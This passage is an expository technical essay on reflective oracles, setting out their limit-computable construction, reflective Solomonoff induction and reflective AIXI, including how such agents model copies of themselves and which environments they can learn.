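The value 1/2 at level 1 has 15 extensions, because there are three options for the first query and five for the second. The values 0 and 1 have 10 extensions each. These 35 extensions give only 25 distinct partial oracles at level 2, because some partial oracles extend two level 1 values. For example, one with a first value of 1/4 extends both 0 and 1/2. Leike and colleagues call the structure a tree, but Wyeth and colleagues correctly describe it as a directed graph.

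The search picks an extension that passes the check and continues from there. If no extension passes, it backtracks to the previous level and tries another option. Three facts ensure that it approaches a reflective oracle:

1. An infinite path exists. Take any reflective oracle and, at each level k, round its answers to the first k queries to the nearest multiples of 2^−k. Each rounded version passes the check and extends the one before.
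2. The search settles down at every level. There are finitely many partial oracles at each level and finitely many ways to reach them, so the search can backtrack to that level only finitely often. Its choice there eventually becomes permanent.
3. The values converge. Once the choices at level k and above are permanent, a value can move by at most 2^−(k+1) + 2^−(k+2) + … = 2^−k in total.

The limit is reflective because the lower bounds rise to the true probabilities as k grows. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability above p when it runs with the limiting oracle. At some level the lower bound also exceeds p. From then on the check forces the value for (T, x, p) to be 1, so the limit is 1. The same argument works for output 0.

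Leike and colleagues call this a constructive existence proof. The search is an explicit program, but the first of the three facts assumes that a reflective oracle exists, and they cite the earlier fixed-point proof for that. Their new result is that an ordinary program can approach a reflective oracle.

For more than two output symbols, Wyeth and colleagues give each symbol its own values and strengthen the check. For each machine, input and symbol, the values must not rise as the threshold p rises, and at most one value may lie strictly between 0 and 1. In addition, the largest thresholds with the value 1 must add up to at most 1 across the symbols, and the smallest thresholds with the value 0 must add up to at least 1. For example, if the symbols A, B and C have largest thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 and smallest thresholds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, the sums are 0.7 and 1.3, which meet both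 conditions. As the list covers more thresholds, both sums approach 1, so the cutoffs in the limit form a full probability distribution. With two symbols, this version produces a step reflective oracle.

### Why no program computes the oracle

Some limit-computable quantities are also estimable, but reflective oracles are not. Suppose a program could compute, to within 1/4, the probability that some reflective oracle returns 1. Let D be a machine that runs this program on the query about whether D itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. D outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

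D always stops and uses no randomness, so it outputs the same bit every time. The oracle must therefore return 1 with certainty or 0 with certainty, and an estimate to within 1/4 shows which. But D outputs 0 if the oracle returns 1, and 1 if it returns 0, so either answer is a contradiction. The liar machine causes no contradiction because it only receives a random bit from the oracle, whereas D would estimate the probability that the bit is 1.

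Leike and colleagues call a program that limit-computes something an "anytime algorithm" because it always has a current answer, but one cannot tell when that answer has become accurate. No rate of convergence is known, and no program could supply one for every query. If it could, one could run the search for the stated time and compute the oracle to within 1/4, which is impossible.

The uncertainty comes from backtracking. If the choices from level 20 onwards were known to be permanent, the first 20 answers would be accurate to about one part in a million. But suppose one of those queries is about a machine that outputs 1 after a million steps, with p = 1/2. The value 0 can pass every check until level 1,000,000, where the machine's output appears and the search has to backtrack and replace the 0 with 1. No program can rule out such reversals in general.

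The computation is also too large to be practical. With ten queries there are already about 10^30 partial oracles, and the check at that level covers only ten steps of each machine's run. Asking only about machines that stop within a time limit avoids the unbounded wait. *Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* describes such oracles as "explicitly computable".

### Why it cannot serve as a halting oracle

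A reflective oracle answers questions about what machines output, but Leike and colleagues prove that no single method for finding out whether a machine stops works with every reflective oracle.

Suppose such a method existed, as an oracle machine H that takes an ordinary program as input. With any reflective oracle, H outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if the program stops, and 0 with probability above 1/2 if it runs forever. Let O be the limit-computable oracle from the search.

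1. Asking O whether H outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 gives a certain answer for every program, so any machine with access to O has a reliable halting test.
2. A machine can use this test to find O's probabilities. For any n, one can write a program that runs through the guesses after the nth and stops if it finds one that differs from the nth by more than 1/4. The halting test reveals whether this program would stop. Since the guesses converge, trying n = 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually leads to a guess after which no such difference occurs. That guess is within 1/4 of the true probability.
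3. The machine D from the previous argument can therefore estimate O's probability of returning 1 to the query about D, and output the opposite. D always stops and always outputs the same bit, so the same contradiction follows.

The published wording of this result requires only that H output 1 with probability below 1/2 when the program runs forever. This is too weak, because a machine without an oracle can meet that condition by running the program and outputting 1 if it stops. The proof requires H to output 0 with probability above 1/2 when the program runs forever, as assumed here.

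### Between computable and halting

The consistent guessing problem, which Scott Aaronson named, helps to show how a reflective oracle can be uncomputable and still weaker than a halting oracle. The solver is given a machine that returns true, returns false or never stops. The solver must give the same answer as the machine if it returns one, and may give either answer if it never stops. A reflective oracle gives a permitted answer when asked about the machine at p = 1/2, though the answer may vary between calls if the machine never stops.

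The forum post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that no fixed method turns every consistent guessing oracle into a halting oracle. If a machine halts with every possible guessing oracle, a program can eventually confirm this by searching for a proof from axioms that describe the machine and the permitted guesses. A halting oracle can therefore decide whether a given machine halts with every guessing oracle. But if a fixed method turned guesses into halting answers, any machine that uses a halting oracle could be translated into one that uses a guessing oracle. A halting oracle could then decide whether machines with a halting oracle halt, which is impossible.

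A commenter on the post uses the low basis theorem of computability theory to claim a stronger result, that describing a reflective oracle "has low solutions too." An oracle is low if the halting problem for machines that use it is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. A low oracle cannot solve the halting problem, since machines with a halting oracle have a strictly harder halting problem of their own. The theorem guarantees that a search tree with finite checks and at least one infinite path has a low infinite path. The commenter gives no proof, but the claim is plausible because the search for a reflective oracle has this form.

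### Many oracles, some of them much stronger

The search finds only one of many reflective oracles, and which one depends on the order in which it tries the options. Others can be far harder to compute. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any probability measure, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle lets a machine compute it.

If a machine N never halts on any input and makes no queries, then for any choice of N's cutoffs, some reflective oracle has those cutoffs. One can therefore set the cutoff on each input x to the probability that the chosen measure assigns to a 1 after x. A binary search for N's cutoffs then recovers the measure.

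The same construction can produce a reflective oracle that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. If N's cutoff is 1 on inputs that encode a program that halts and 0 on all others, then asking the oracle about N at p = 1/2 decides whether a program halts. This is compatible with Leike and colleagues' theorem, which only excludes a method that works with every reflective oracle. However, their proof shows that such an oracle cannot be limit-computable, since a machine could otherwise use the oracle's halting answers to compute the oracle's own probabilities.

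Limit-computable oracles are rare among reflective oracles. There are only countably many machines, so each oracle makes only countably many measures computable. Since there are uncountably many measures, there must be uncountably many reflective oracles, and at most countably many of them are limit-computable. An agent that uses a reflective oracle is therefore guaranteed to be limit-computable only if we choose a suitable oracle for it.

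Wyeth and colleagues prove that every estimable measure is computable with every reflective oracle. They leave open whether any other measures are.

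## How does an AIXI-style agent use a reflective oracle to model its own copies?

A reflective oracle gives every machine that uses it a full probability distribution, and each of these machines can estimate the others' distributions without running them. An AIXI-style agent also needs a mixture of all these distributions that a machine with the same oracle can compute, and a rule for choosing actions from the mixture's predictions. In their 2015 paper on game theory, Fallenstein and colleagues suggested that such a mixture could predict an environment that contains the predictor. Their paper on Solomonoff induction and AIXI, from the same year, constructs the predictor (reflective Solomonoff induction) and the agent (reflective AIXI).

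### Reflective Solomonoff induction

A hypothesis here is an oracle machine that takes the bits so far as input and outputs the next bit. To predict the bit that follows a string x, Fallenstein and colleagues use rejection sampling:

1. Pick a machine at random, with more weight on shorter programs.
2. Replace it with its completion, which always answers.
3. Compute the probability that the completed machine gives to the past bits x. Keep the machine with this probability, and otherwise discard it and return to step 1.
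4. Run the completed machine on x and output its bit.

Suppose there are only two machines. One flips a fair coin and has weight 3/4, and the other always outputs 1 and has weight 1/4. The past is 11. The first machine gives this past a probability of 1/4, so the chance of picking and keeping it in a given round is 3/4 · 1/4 = 3/16. For the second machine, the chance is 1/4 · 1 = 4/16. The kept machine is therefore the coin with probability 3/7 and the constant machine with probability 4/7, and the next bit is 1 with probability 3/7 · 1/2 + 4/7 = 11/14. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers, so discarding machines that fit the past badly has the same effect as updating the weights.

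The sampler stops with probability 1, because the coin-flipping machine gives every past a positive probability and the sampler will eventually pick and keep a machine. It is therefore an oracle machine that always answers, so it belongs to its own hypothesis class. It can even pick itself in step 1. It then asks the oracle about its own output, as it would for any other machine, without starting a second run of itself.

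### Priors that do not sum to one

Step 1 requires weights that a machine can sample from. One way to get them is to pick a length n with probability 2^−n and then pick n random bits, which gives each n-bit program a weight of 2^−2n. These weights sum to one, but they are small, such as 2^−2000 for a program of 1,000 bits.

Solomonoff induction usually gives a hypothesis the weight 2^−K, where K is the length of its shortest description. For the same program, this weight is at least about 2^−1000, and much larger if the program has a regular structure. These weights are only lower semicomputable, because a shorter description may always be found later, and they sum to less than one. Rejection sampling does not work with them, according to a comment on Fallenstein's forum post *single bit reflective oracles are enough*.

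A natural way to sample with such weights is to feed coin flips to a universal computer until it prints the description of a machine. With some probability g, it never does. Let α be the chance that a round ends with a kept machine. Rounds repeat until a machine is kept or the computer runs forever, so the sampler returns an answer with probability α/(α + g). While g stays fixed, α shrinks as the past gets longer, because even a good hypothesis assigns a tiny probability to a long random-looking string. If g = 0.1 and α = 2^−10, the sampler returns an answer about 1% of the time. The oracle can assign the other 99% of the probability arbitrarily, so the predictions need not reflect the evidence.

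### A machine that asks about itself

Wyeth and colleagues give a construction that works for any lower semicomputable weights. They state it for mixtures of policies, and Kusum uses it for prediction with the weights 2^−K. Write w(ν) for the weight of a completed machine ν. The aim is to predict the next symbol a with the probability

Σ w(ν)·ν(xa) / Σ w(ν)·ν(x)

A machine can approach both sums from below but in general not their ratio, and sampling from the ratio would require that. The solution is to replace the denominator with a number that a machine can estimate to any precision. Let Q be the following machine, and let ξ be its completion. On input x, Q does this:

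1. It obtains its own description, by Kleene's recursion theorem.
2. It estimates ξ(x), the probability that its own completed predictions gave to the past. For each earlier position, it runs a binary search with questions to the oracle about Q, and it multiplies the results.
3. For each symbol a, it computes rising estimates of Σ w(ν)·ν(xa) / ξ(x).
4. It draws a random point between 0 and 1, and assigns stretches of this interval to the symbols as the estimates rise. It outputs the symbol whose stretch comes to cover the point. If no stretch ever covers it, Q runs forever.

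In the words of Wyeth and colleagues, Q proceeds by "pretending that it has already been completed." It queries the oracle about its own output instead of simulating itself. In step 2, these queries concern only its output on shorter inputs. In step 3, Q is one of the machines in the sum, so it also queries the oracle about its output on the present input, and the oracle answers this query like any other.

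If the coin-flipping machine and the constant machine now have a weight of 1/4 each, half of the total weight is missing. On the empty string, Q outputs 1 with probability 1/4 · 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/8 and 0 with probability 1/8, and otherwise loops. The oracle may set the completed probability of a 1 anywhere from 3/8 to 7/8. If it chooses 1/2 and the first bit is a 1, then ξ(1) = 1/2. The weighted sums for 11 and 10 are 5/16 and 1/16. Q divides these by ξ(1), so it outputs 1 with probability 5/8 and 0 with probability 1/8.

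The mixture made a 1 three times as likely as a 0 at the first step, but the completed machine made them equally likely. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may not preserve such ratios, but it does preserve dominance.

### Why the mixture is dominant

A completion never gives a symbol less probability than the machine itself does. Therefore

ξ(xa) = ξ(x) · ξ(a|x) ≥ ξ(x) · Σ w(ν)·ν(xa) / ξ(x) = Σ w(ν)·ν(xa)

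Q can use its own completion as the denominator because the factor ξ(x) cancels. The last sum is at least w(ν)·ν(xa) for every hypothesis ν, so ξ is a dominant mixture.

For Q to be well defined, the probabilities in step 3 must sum to at most one and the denominator must never be zero. The probabilities sum to Σ w(ν)·ν(x) / ξ(x), which is at most one if the inequality holds for x. The inequality holds for the empty string because the weights sum to at most one, and it extends to longer strings by induction. The denominator is never zero because the mixture includes a coin-flipping machine, which gives every string a positive probability.

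In the example, ξ(11) is at least 5/16, and it equals 5/16 if the oracle picks the lowest permitted value, 5/8, for the second bit. On input 11, Q then outputs 1 with probability 9/10 and 0 with probability 1/10. Because Q never loops on this input, the oracle has no choice left to make on this path.

As a completed machine, ξ belongs to the class that it dominates. Solomonoff's M also belongs to the class that it dominates, but its predictions are in general only limit-computable, whereas a machine with the oracle can estimate ξ's predictions to any precision. Kusum proves that any hypothesis a program can compute from ξ's predictions also belongs to the class. Environments can therefore include the predictor as a component, and ξ gives those environments positive weight.

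### What dominance guarantees

The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. It is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for a probability of 1/8. Suppose that the true environment μ has a prior weight of 2^−20. By dominance, ξ(x) ≥ 2^−20 · μ(x) for every string x, and so

log₂ (μ(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ 20

Both μ(x) and ξ(x) are products of one probability per step, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over the steps. Each term is the log loss of ξ at that step minus the log loss of a predictor that knew μ from the start. The total excess loss of ξ therefore never exceeds 20 bits, on any sequence of any length.

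Averaged over the sequences that μ generates, the excess loss at each step is never negative, because nobody can expect a lower log loss than someone who uses the true probabilities. These expected excess losses add up to at most 20 bits over infinitely many steps, so they must shrink towards zero. If μ is deterministic, someone who knows it has no loss, so the predictor's entire loss is excess. The predictor loses at least one bit whenever it gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 20 times.

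Kusum states the bound in natural logarithms, so 20 bits become 20 · ln 2, or about 13.9. Pinsker's inequality, which relates log loss to squared error, then limits the total expected squared error to about 6.9. This is 0.35 per bit of description, as in Solomonoff's theorem. On average, the prediction is therefore off by more than 0.1 at no more than 693 steps.

### An environment that outputs the less likely bit

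Every computable predictor fails on the sequence whose next bit is always the one to which it assigns a lower probability. A machine C with a reflective oracle can generate this sequence. C queries the oracle on whether the predictor outputs 1 after x with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. C is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor has to learn it.

Suppose the weights sum to one and C starts with a weight of 0.1. For simplicity, let the other hypotheses together always predict a 1 with probability 0.8.

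| Step | Weight of C | Predicted probability of a 1 | Oracle returns 1 with probability | C outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1 with probability 0.39 |

At the first step, the other hypotheses contribute 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72 to the probability of a 1, so the prediction exceeds 1/2 whatever C does. The oracle returns 1 with certainty, and C outputs 0. The other hypotheses gave 0 a probability of only 0.2, so the weight of C rises to 0.1/0.28, or about 0.36. The same happens at the second step.

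By the third step, C has enough weight to move the prediction to either side of 1/2. If the prediction were above 1/2, C would output 0 with certainty, which would make the prediction about 0.21. If it were below 1/2, C would output 1 with certainty, which would make the prediction about 0.95. The prediction must therefore be exactly 1/2, which requires the oracle to return 1 with probability 0.608.

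The bound from the previous section shows how long this can take in general. Whenever the prediction differs from 1/2, C outputs the less likely bit, so the predictor incurs more than 1 bit of log loss, while someone who knows C incurs none. If C has a prior weight of 2^−20, the prediction differs from 1/2 fewer than 20 times on average. After the last of these, it is exactly 1/2, which is the solution that Fallenstein and colleagues give. The oracle's odds must also approach 1/2, because any lasting bias in C's bits would produce unlimited excess loss. C's output therefore comes to resemble a series of fair coin flips.

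### From predictions to values

An agent needs hypotheses that respond to its actions. In *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, an environment is a machine that takes the whole history of actions and observations, plus the bits of the next observation produced so far, and outputs the next bit of that observation. Wyeth and colleagues instead let the machine output a whole percept as one symbol. The mixture machine is built as before, but it takes the actions as given and assigns probabilities only to percepts. Completion matters here too, because no program can list exactly those environments that always produce a percept. With a reflective oracle, every machine counts as an environment.

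Reflective AIXI plans as AIXI does, with ξ as its mixture. The value V(a), scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a and acts optimally afterwards. A machine with the oracle can estimate V(a) to any precision because it can estimate the probabilities in ξ and distant rewards contribute little. If each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, all rewards after the first 44 steps together contribute less than 0.01 to V(a).

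### Choosing an action with one question

Suppose action a has a value of 0.62 and action b a value of 0.58. The agent could estimate both to within 0.01, see that a is better, and stop. But if the two values were exactly equal, an agent that kept refining its estimates until it knew which action was better would never act.

Wyeth and colleagues leave the comparison to the oracle. Let T be a machine that outputs a or b, with

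P(T outputs a) = ½ · (V(a) − V(b) + 1)

The probability that T outputs a always lies between 0 and 1, and it is above 1/2 exactly when a is the better action. If the values of a and b are 0.62 and 0.58, it is ½ · (1 + 0.62 − 0.58) = 0.52. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, then takes action a if the answer is 1 and action b if it is 0. Here the oracle answers 1 with certainty, as it would even if the value of a were higher by only a billionth.

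If the values are equal, T outputs a with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle may return either answer. This does no harm because both actions are optimal. The agent always acts after a single question, but it does not learn whether there was a tie.

T stops with probability 1, even when the two actions are tied. It draws a random number digit by digit and refines its estimate of ½ · (V(a) − V(b) + 1) until it is clear which of the two is larger. In a tie, the estimate approaches 1/2, but the random number almost surely differs from 1/2, so T eventually stops. An agent that compares estimates of V(a) and V(b) directly can't resolve a tie.

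With more than two actions, the agent compares each new action with the best one so far, so choosing among four actions takes three oracle queries. The resulting policy is an oracle machine that always outputs an action and is exactly optimal for the mixture ξ. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are the policy's action probabilities. The best upper bound that Leike and Hutter give for exactly optimal AIXI is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

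### An environment that contains a copy

Two copies of reflective AIXI walk towards each other along a two-lane corridor and simultaneously pick the left or right lane. Both receive a reward of 1 if they pick different lanes and 0 if they collide, and each sees which lane the other picked. Then they turn round and repeat this forever.

From the point of view of the first agent, the second one is part of the environment. A machine E can generate this environment. Given the first agent's history and its latest action, E does the following:

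1. It rewrites the history from the other side, by swapping the two agents' actions.
2. It runs the program of reflective AIXI on the rewritten history, which yields the copy's action.
3. It compares the two actions, and outputs the copy's lane and the reward.

If the agents could not see each other's moves, E would have to weight every history the copy might have had by its probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that a machine with the oracle can do this for any computable game and any number of players whose policies are reflective-oracle-computable. They also check that the result does not depend on the first agent's own policy. E therefore needs the copy's program and the rules of the game, and it receives the first agent's actions as input.

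Without an oracle, E would be useless as a hypothesis. To choose a lane, the first agent would simulate E, which would run the copy, which would simulate its own environment, which contains the first agent, and so on. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups is poisoned from what his opponent thinks he will think.

With the oracle, the agent chooses a lane by asking one question about T. The question leads round in a circle:

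- T's output probabilities depend on the values of the two lanes, which T would estimate by asking about the mixture machine Q.
- Q would ask about every environment in the class, including E.
- E would run the copy's program.
- The copy's program would ask one question about T, on the copy's history.

Asking the oracle is a single step that returns a bit at once, so the regress stops at the first question, wherever in the circle one begins. The agent's run ends after its one question about T, and T does not run. A run of E also ends, because the copy inside it asks one question and then acts. If each of these links were a simulation, the circle would be an endless loop.

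The circularity remains, but it is now in the oracle, whose answers about T, Q, E and the copy must all be consistent with one another. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that such answers exist. Both agents must also use the same oracle, because a copy with a different oracle would be a different kind of machine, which the first agent's oracle would not be guaranteed to describe correctly.

Since E always produces an output, completion leaves it unchanged, and it is in the agent's mixture. Ordinary AIXI's mixture could not include such an environment. The agent does not have to know in advance that it shares the corridor with anyone. It learns this as it learns any other regularity, by giving more weight to E as the percepts support it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that this gives the agents a grain of truth, which means that their beliefs assign positive weight to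 what the others actually do.

If E has a prior weight of 2^−20, the earlier bound implies that the total expected log loss of the first agent's predictions is at most 20 bits higher than if it had known from the start that it was facing a copy of itself. This holds however long the two agents interact.

The bound limits the agent's prediction errors, and only on percepts that follow the actions it takes. It does not limit lost reward. Suppose one action always yields a reward of 0.5 and another would always yield 0.9, but the agent's prior makes it expect disaster from the second. The agent takes the first action forever and predicts every reward correctly, so its log loss stops growing, but it forgoes 0.4 in reward at each step. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent with a grain of truth can fail this way because it may never explore the actions that would correct its beliefs.

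## Which environments can the agent learn, and which are beyond it?

The bounds on reflective AIXI's prediction errors hold only if the true environment is among its hypotheses, which depend on the choice of reflective oracle. For a fixed reflective oracle O, the class of reflective-oracle-computable environments, or the reflective class for short, consists of the completions of all machines that read a history and an action, may query O, and output a percept.

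Leike and colleagues state that if the agent follows a policy forever in an environment μ from this class, the value its mixture ξ assigns to that policy converges with probability 1 to the policy's true value in μ. The agent therefore learns how much reward its actual behaviour will bring, though not necessarily what it would gain by behaving differently.

### Bounds on the class

Wyeth and colleagues prove that the reflective class lies between two levels of computability:

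estimable environments ⊂ reflective class ⊂ limit-computable environments

For the first inclusion, let ν be an estimable environment. A machine can estimate the probability that ν gives to the percepts so far, and the probability that it gives to the same percepts followed by a percept a. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that a comes next, so the machine can sample the next percept. It never queries the oracle, so the argument works with every reflective oracle. The sampling can fail only on a history to which ν gives probability zero, such as one where a two-headed coin has landed tails. The machine may then run forever without finding a positive denominator. If it does, the oracle completes its output arbitrarily, which does no harm because ν also gives probability zero to every continuation of that history.

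The second inclusion requires the oracle O to be limit-computable, like the one produced by the search through partial oracles. A program with a halting oracle can then compute the probabilities of O's answers to any precision, so it can carry out the binary search for the completed probabilities. Anything such a program can estimate is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues omit this condition on O from the theorem's statement, but the inclusion fails without it, because every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle.

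They add that a simple diagonal argument shows the first inclusion is strict. One such argument uses an environment that ignores the agent's actions and draws each bit from ξ's predictions. This environment belongs to the reflective class. If it were estimable, a program could estimate each of ξ's predictions to within 0.1, and a second program could always output the bit with the lower estimate. ξ would give each of these bits a probability of at most 0.6, and the first n bits together at most 0.6^n. But the second program's output is a computable sequence, so it has some positive weight w in ξ, and by dominance ξ gives its first n bits a probability of at least w for every n. These bounds contradict each other once 0.6^n falls below w, which happens at the 28th bit if w is 2^−20, so the environment is not estimable.

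### Comparison with AIXI's hypotheses

AIXI's environments are lower semicomputable, which means a program can approximate from below the probability of a whole percept sequence, given the actions. The machines behind the reflective class output one percept at a time. If such a machine makes no oracle queries, a program can approximate from below the conditional probability of each next percept. This is a stricter requirement, and Leike and colleagues point out that some lower semicomputable semimeasures fail it.

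The reason is that a product of rising estimates also rises, but a ratio of them can fall. Suppose a program has found a probability of at least 3/16 for the string x1 and at least 4/16 for x, so it estimates the probability of a 1 after x as 3/4. If the program then finds another 4/16 of probability for x0, its estimate for x rises to 8/16 and the ratio drops to 3/8. Wyeth and Hutter note that a diagonal argument for the universal mixture shows that conditional probabilities can have no approximation from below even when the probabilities of whole sequences do.

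Reflective AIXI has all of AIXI's hypotheses that always produce another percept, because any lower semicomputable environment of this kind is estimable. The reflective class excludes AIXI's other hypotheses, which can stop producing percepts, but the method behind the mixture machine Q supplies a substitute for each one.

Let ν be one of AIXI's hypotheses, and leave the actions out of the notation. Let R be a machine that outputs the percept a after the history x with probability

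ν(xa) / ρ(x)

where ρ is R's own completion, which R estimates by querying the oracle about itself. As with Q, the denominator cancels, so ρ(x) ≥ ν(x) for every x. The substitute ρ therefore never fits the data worse than ν does.

The two hypotheses can still imply different values. Suppose a machine outputs a reward of 1 and then runs forever without outputting another percept. The version of AIXI that counts every reward received expects no further reward under this hypothesis. In the reflective class, the oracle supplies the missing percepts, which could contain a reward of 1 at every later step. To describe an environment that shuts down for good, a machine in this class has to keep outputting empty observations with a reward of 0. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an alternative oracle that answers questions directly about the mixture's predictions, so the probability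 of never halting contributes nothing to those predictions.

### A simulation with copies of the agent

A program might simulate a town where the weather depends on coin flips and the residents follow fixed rules. This environment is estimable, so it belongs to both AIXI's class and the reflective class. If reflective AIXI controls some of the residents, the simulation is still in the reflective class, because a machine with the oracle can run the agent's program for each of those residents. These copies of the agent can start with different priors, since a single reflective oracle supports mixtures with different weights, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out.

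In general, however, the simulation is no longer in AIXI's class, because no program can estimate the probabilities of reflective AIXI's actions. If one could, a second program could always pick an action whose probability is clearly positive. The second program would be deterministic, and it would be optimal for ξ because reflective AIXI only takes actions that are optimal for ξ. Leike and Hutter's argument that no program computes AIXI's policy also rules out this program, because ξ, like AIXI's mixture, gives every computable environment positive weight.

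### Environments outside the class

There are only countably many oracle machines, so most environments are outside any given reflective class. Many of the excluded environments are of little interest. For example, an environment that replays a fixed, infinite list of past coin flips is almost certainly outside the class, but an agent that has not seen the list can do no better than predict each flip with probability 1/2. That is also the right prediction for an environment that flips a fair coin at each step, which is inside the class.

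An environment that prints solutions to the halting problem is outside the reflective class whenever O is limit-computable. Its t-th bit is 1 if the t-th program in a list of all programs halts, and 0 if that program runs forever. If this environment were in the class, a machine with O could print the same bits with certainty, and so could decide whether any given program halts. For such an O, Leike and colleagues' proof that reflective oracles are not halting oracles rules this out.

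With such an oracle, the agent cannot even reach a point after which it predicts every bit reliably. Suppose ξ gave the correct bit a probability above 0.6 at all but finitely many steps. A machine could then estimate ξ's predictions, correct the finitely many exceptions from a list, and decide the halting problem after all. The agent may still be right about many programs, such as those that halt quickly.

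The halting environment is limit-computable, since a program can guess 0 and switch to 1 if it sees the t-th program stop. The second inclusion is therefore also strict for every limit-computable oracle. Some specially built oracles solve the halting problem, and with one of these, the class includes the halting environment.

For every reflective oracle O, an environment that describes O itself lies outside the class. Given a fixed list of all queries, this environment prints 1 as its t-th bit if O returns 1 to the t-th query with probability above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. If a machine with O could print these bits with certainty, another machine could look up the bit for the query about itself and output the opposite, contradicting that bit. An environment that puts each query to O and prints the answer is inside the class, so the agent can learn to predict O's random answers, even though it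 cannot learn exactly which queries O answers with 1 more than half the time.

### Learning part of an environment

An environment outside the class may still have parts that the agent can learn. Kusum asks how well the reflective predictor does against a rival that predicts only some of the bits. For example, the odd-numbered bits could be the solutions to the halting problem, with each even-numbered bit repeating the bit before it. Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this kind of copying rule.

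Because the reflective class contains machines that use ξ's predictions, it includes a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as ξ on the odd-numbered bits and applies the copying rule on the even-numbered ones. Suppose its weight is 2^−30. By dominance, ξ's total log loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most 30 bits. Their losses are equal on the odd-numbered bits, and the hypothesis has no loss on the even-numbered ones. So ξ loses at most 30 bits in total on the even-numbered bits, whatever the odd-numbered bits are. In the same way, an agent whose observations follow no computable pattern can still learn to predict its rewards if they depend on the observations by a simple rule.

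### Learning a computable environment without being able to run in it

Wyeth and colleagues remark that their convergence results should still hold when the true environment uses no oracle, provided it belongs to the reflective class. All estimable environments belong to this class, so reflective AIXI could learn to predict the universe if it is computable, possibly with the help of random noise.

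But reflective AIXI could not exist in such a universe, because a program simulating that universe would have to produce the agent's actions with the right probabilities, which no program can do. Reflective AIXI therefore has the same mismatch with computable worlds as the original AIXI. It is embedded in the sense that some of its hypotheses describe worlds containing agents like it, but in all of those worlds machines can consult a reflective oracle.

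A computable world can contain approximations of reflective AIXI. A resident of the simulated town could spend an hour searching for an oracle, then choose an action using the current partial oracle in place of O. The town would still be computable, so the real reflective AIXI could learn to predict it, including the imitator's behaviour. The theorems give no such guarantee about what the imitator can learn. Some of its oracle's answers may be wrong, and it cannot tell which. Like any computable predictor, it does badly on some computable sequence, so its predictions cannot dominate the class.

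Searching longer at every step does not restore the guarantee, because the imitator is still a single program. For any one history, longer searches bring its action probabilities closer to those of reflective AIXI, but the agent has to act after a finite time, and each new history raises new queries. Wyeth and Hutter count reflective AIXI's "stochastic anytime algorithm" as a strength and regard it as a step towards an effective approximation of AIXI, but the existence of such an algorithm does not establish how well the agent performs when the algorithm is stopped.

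### No program acts well in every computable environment

A different design could not remove this gap, because an agent that acts well in all computable environments has to be uncomputable. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves this for policies that do not randomise. Acting well here means being weakly asymptotically optimal, which requires that in each environment in the class, the difference between the best possible value and the policy's value tends to zero on average over time.

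For any computable policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 when the agent's action differs from the one the policy would choose, and 0 otherwise. The policy itself earns 0 forever, while another agent could earn 1 at every step, so the gap in reward per step stays at 1. This proof adapts Legg's argument about predictors to agents.

Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a program that flips coins could succeed, but think it unlikely. Legg's argument, adapted to randomised predictors, supports their view. With two actions, the environment can estimate the policy's action probabilities and reward only the action with the lower estimate. The policy then earns little more than 1/2 per step on average, while the best possible average is 1. Each approximation to reflective AIXI is a coin-flipping program, so each has a computable environment in which it keeps doing badly.

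The same trick fails against an agent with a reflective oracle. The environment has to query the oracle about the agent to find the less likely action. If the agent knows how the environment works, the only consistent solution is that the agent takes each action with probability exactly 1/2, as with the liar machine. The agent randomises only if both actions are equally good, so each earns 1/2 on average and no policy can earn more.

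Uncomputability is necessary for this kind of success but not sufficient. Lattimore and Hutter cite Laurent Orseau's proof that AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal, because it stops exploring in some environments. They construct an uncomputable policy that succeeds in all computable deterministic environments if each step's reward counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. Most of the time, the policy acts optimally for the first environment on a fixed list that is consistent with the history. At step t, it also has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of about log t random actions. They also show that no policy, computable or not, succeeds when the reward at step k has a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), which makes the agent look further ahead as it gets older.

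Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself, not just its average, to tend to zero. Lattimore and Hutter rule this out for deterministic policies with computable discounting, since such a policy would eventually have to stop exploring and could then miss a change in the environment. A randomised policy can keep exploring with shrinking probability and lose less and less expected reward by doing so. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) construct a policy that explores more often when it expects to learn more. It is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments if the agent plans over a bounded horizon.

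Lattimore and Hutter defend computable agents by observing that the environment in their proof is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and that the world does not generally seem so adversarial. A computable agent might also do well in a large but restricted class of environments. Their own policy becomes computable, given random bits, for any class of computable environments that a program can list. But they make an exception for environments that are themselves learning agents, where they foresee a possible "complexity arms race without bound". Reflective oracles address this situation.

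### Environments that every reflective oracle covers

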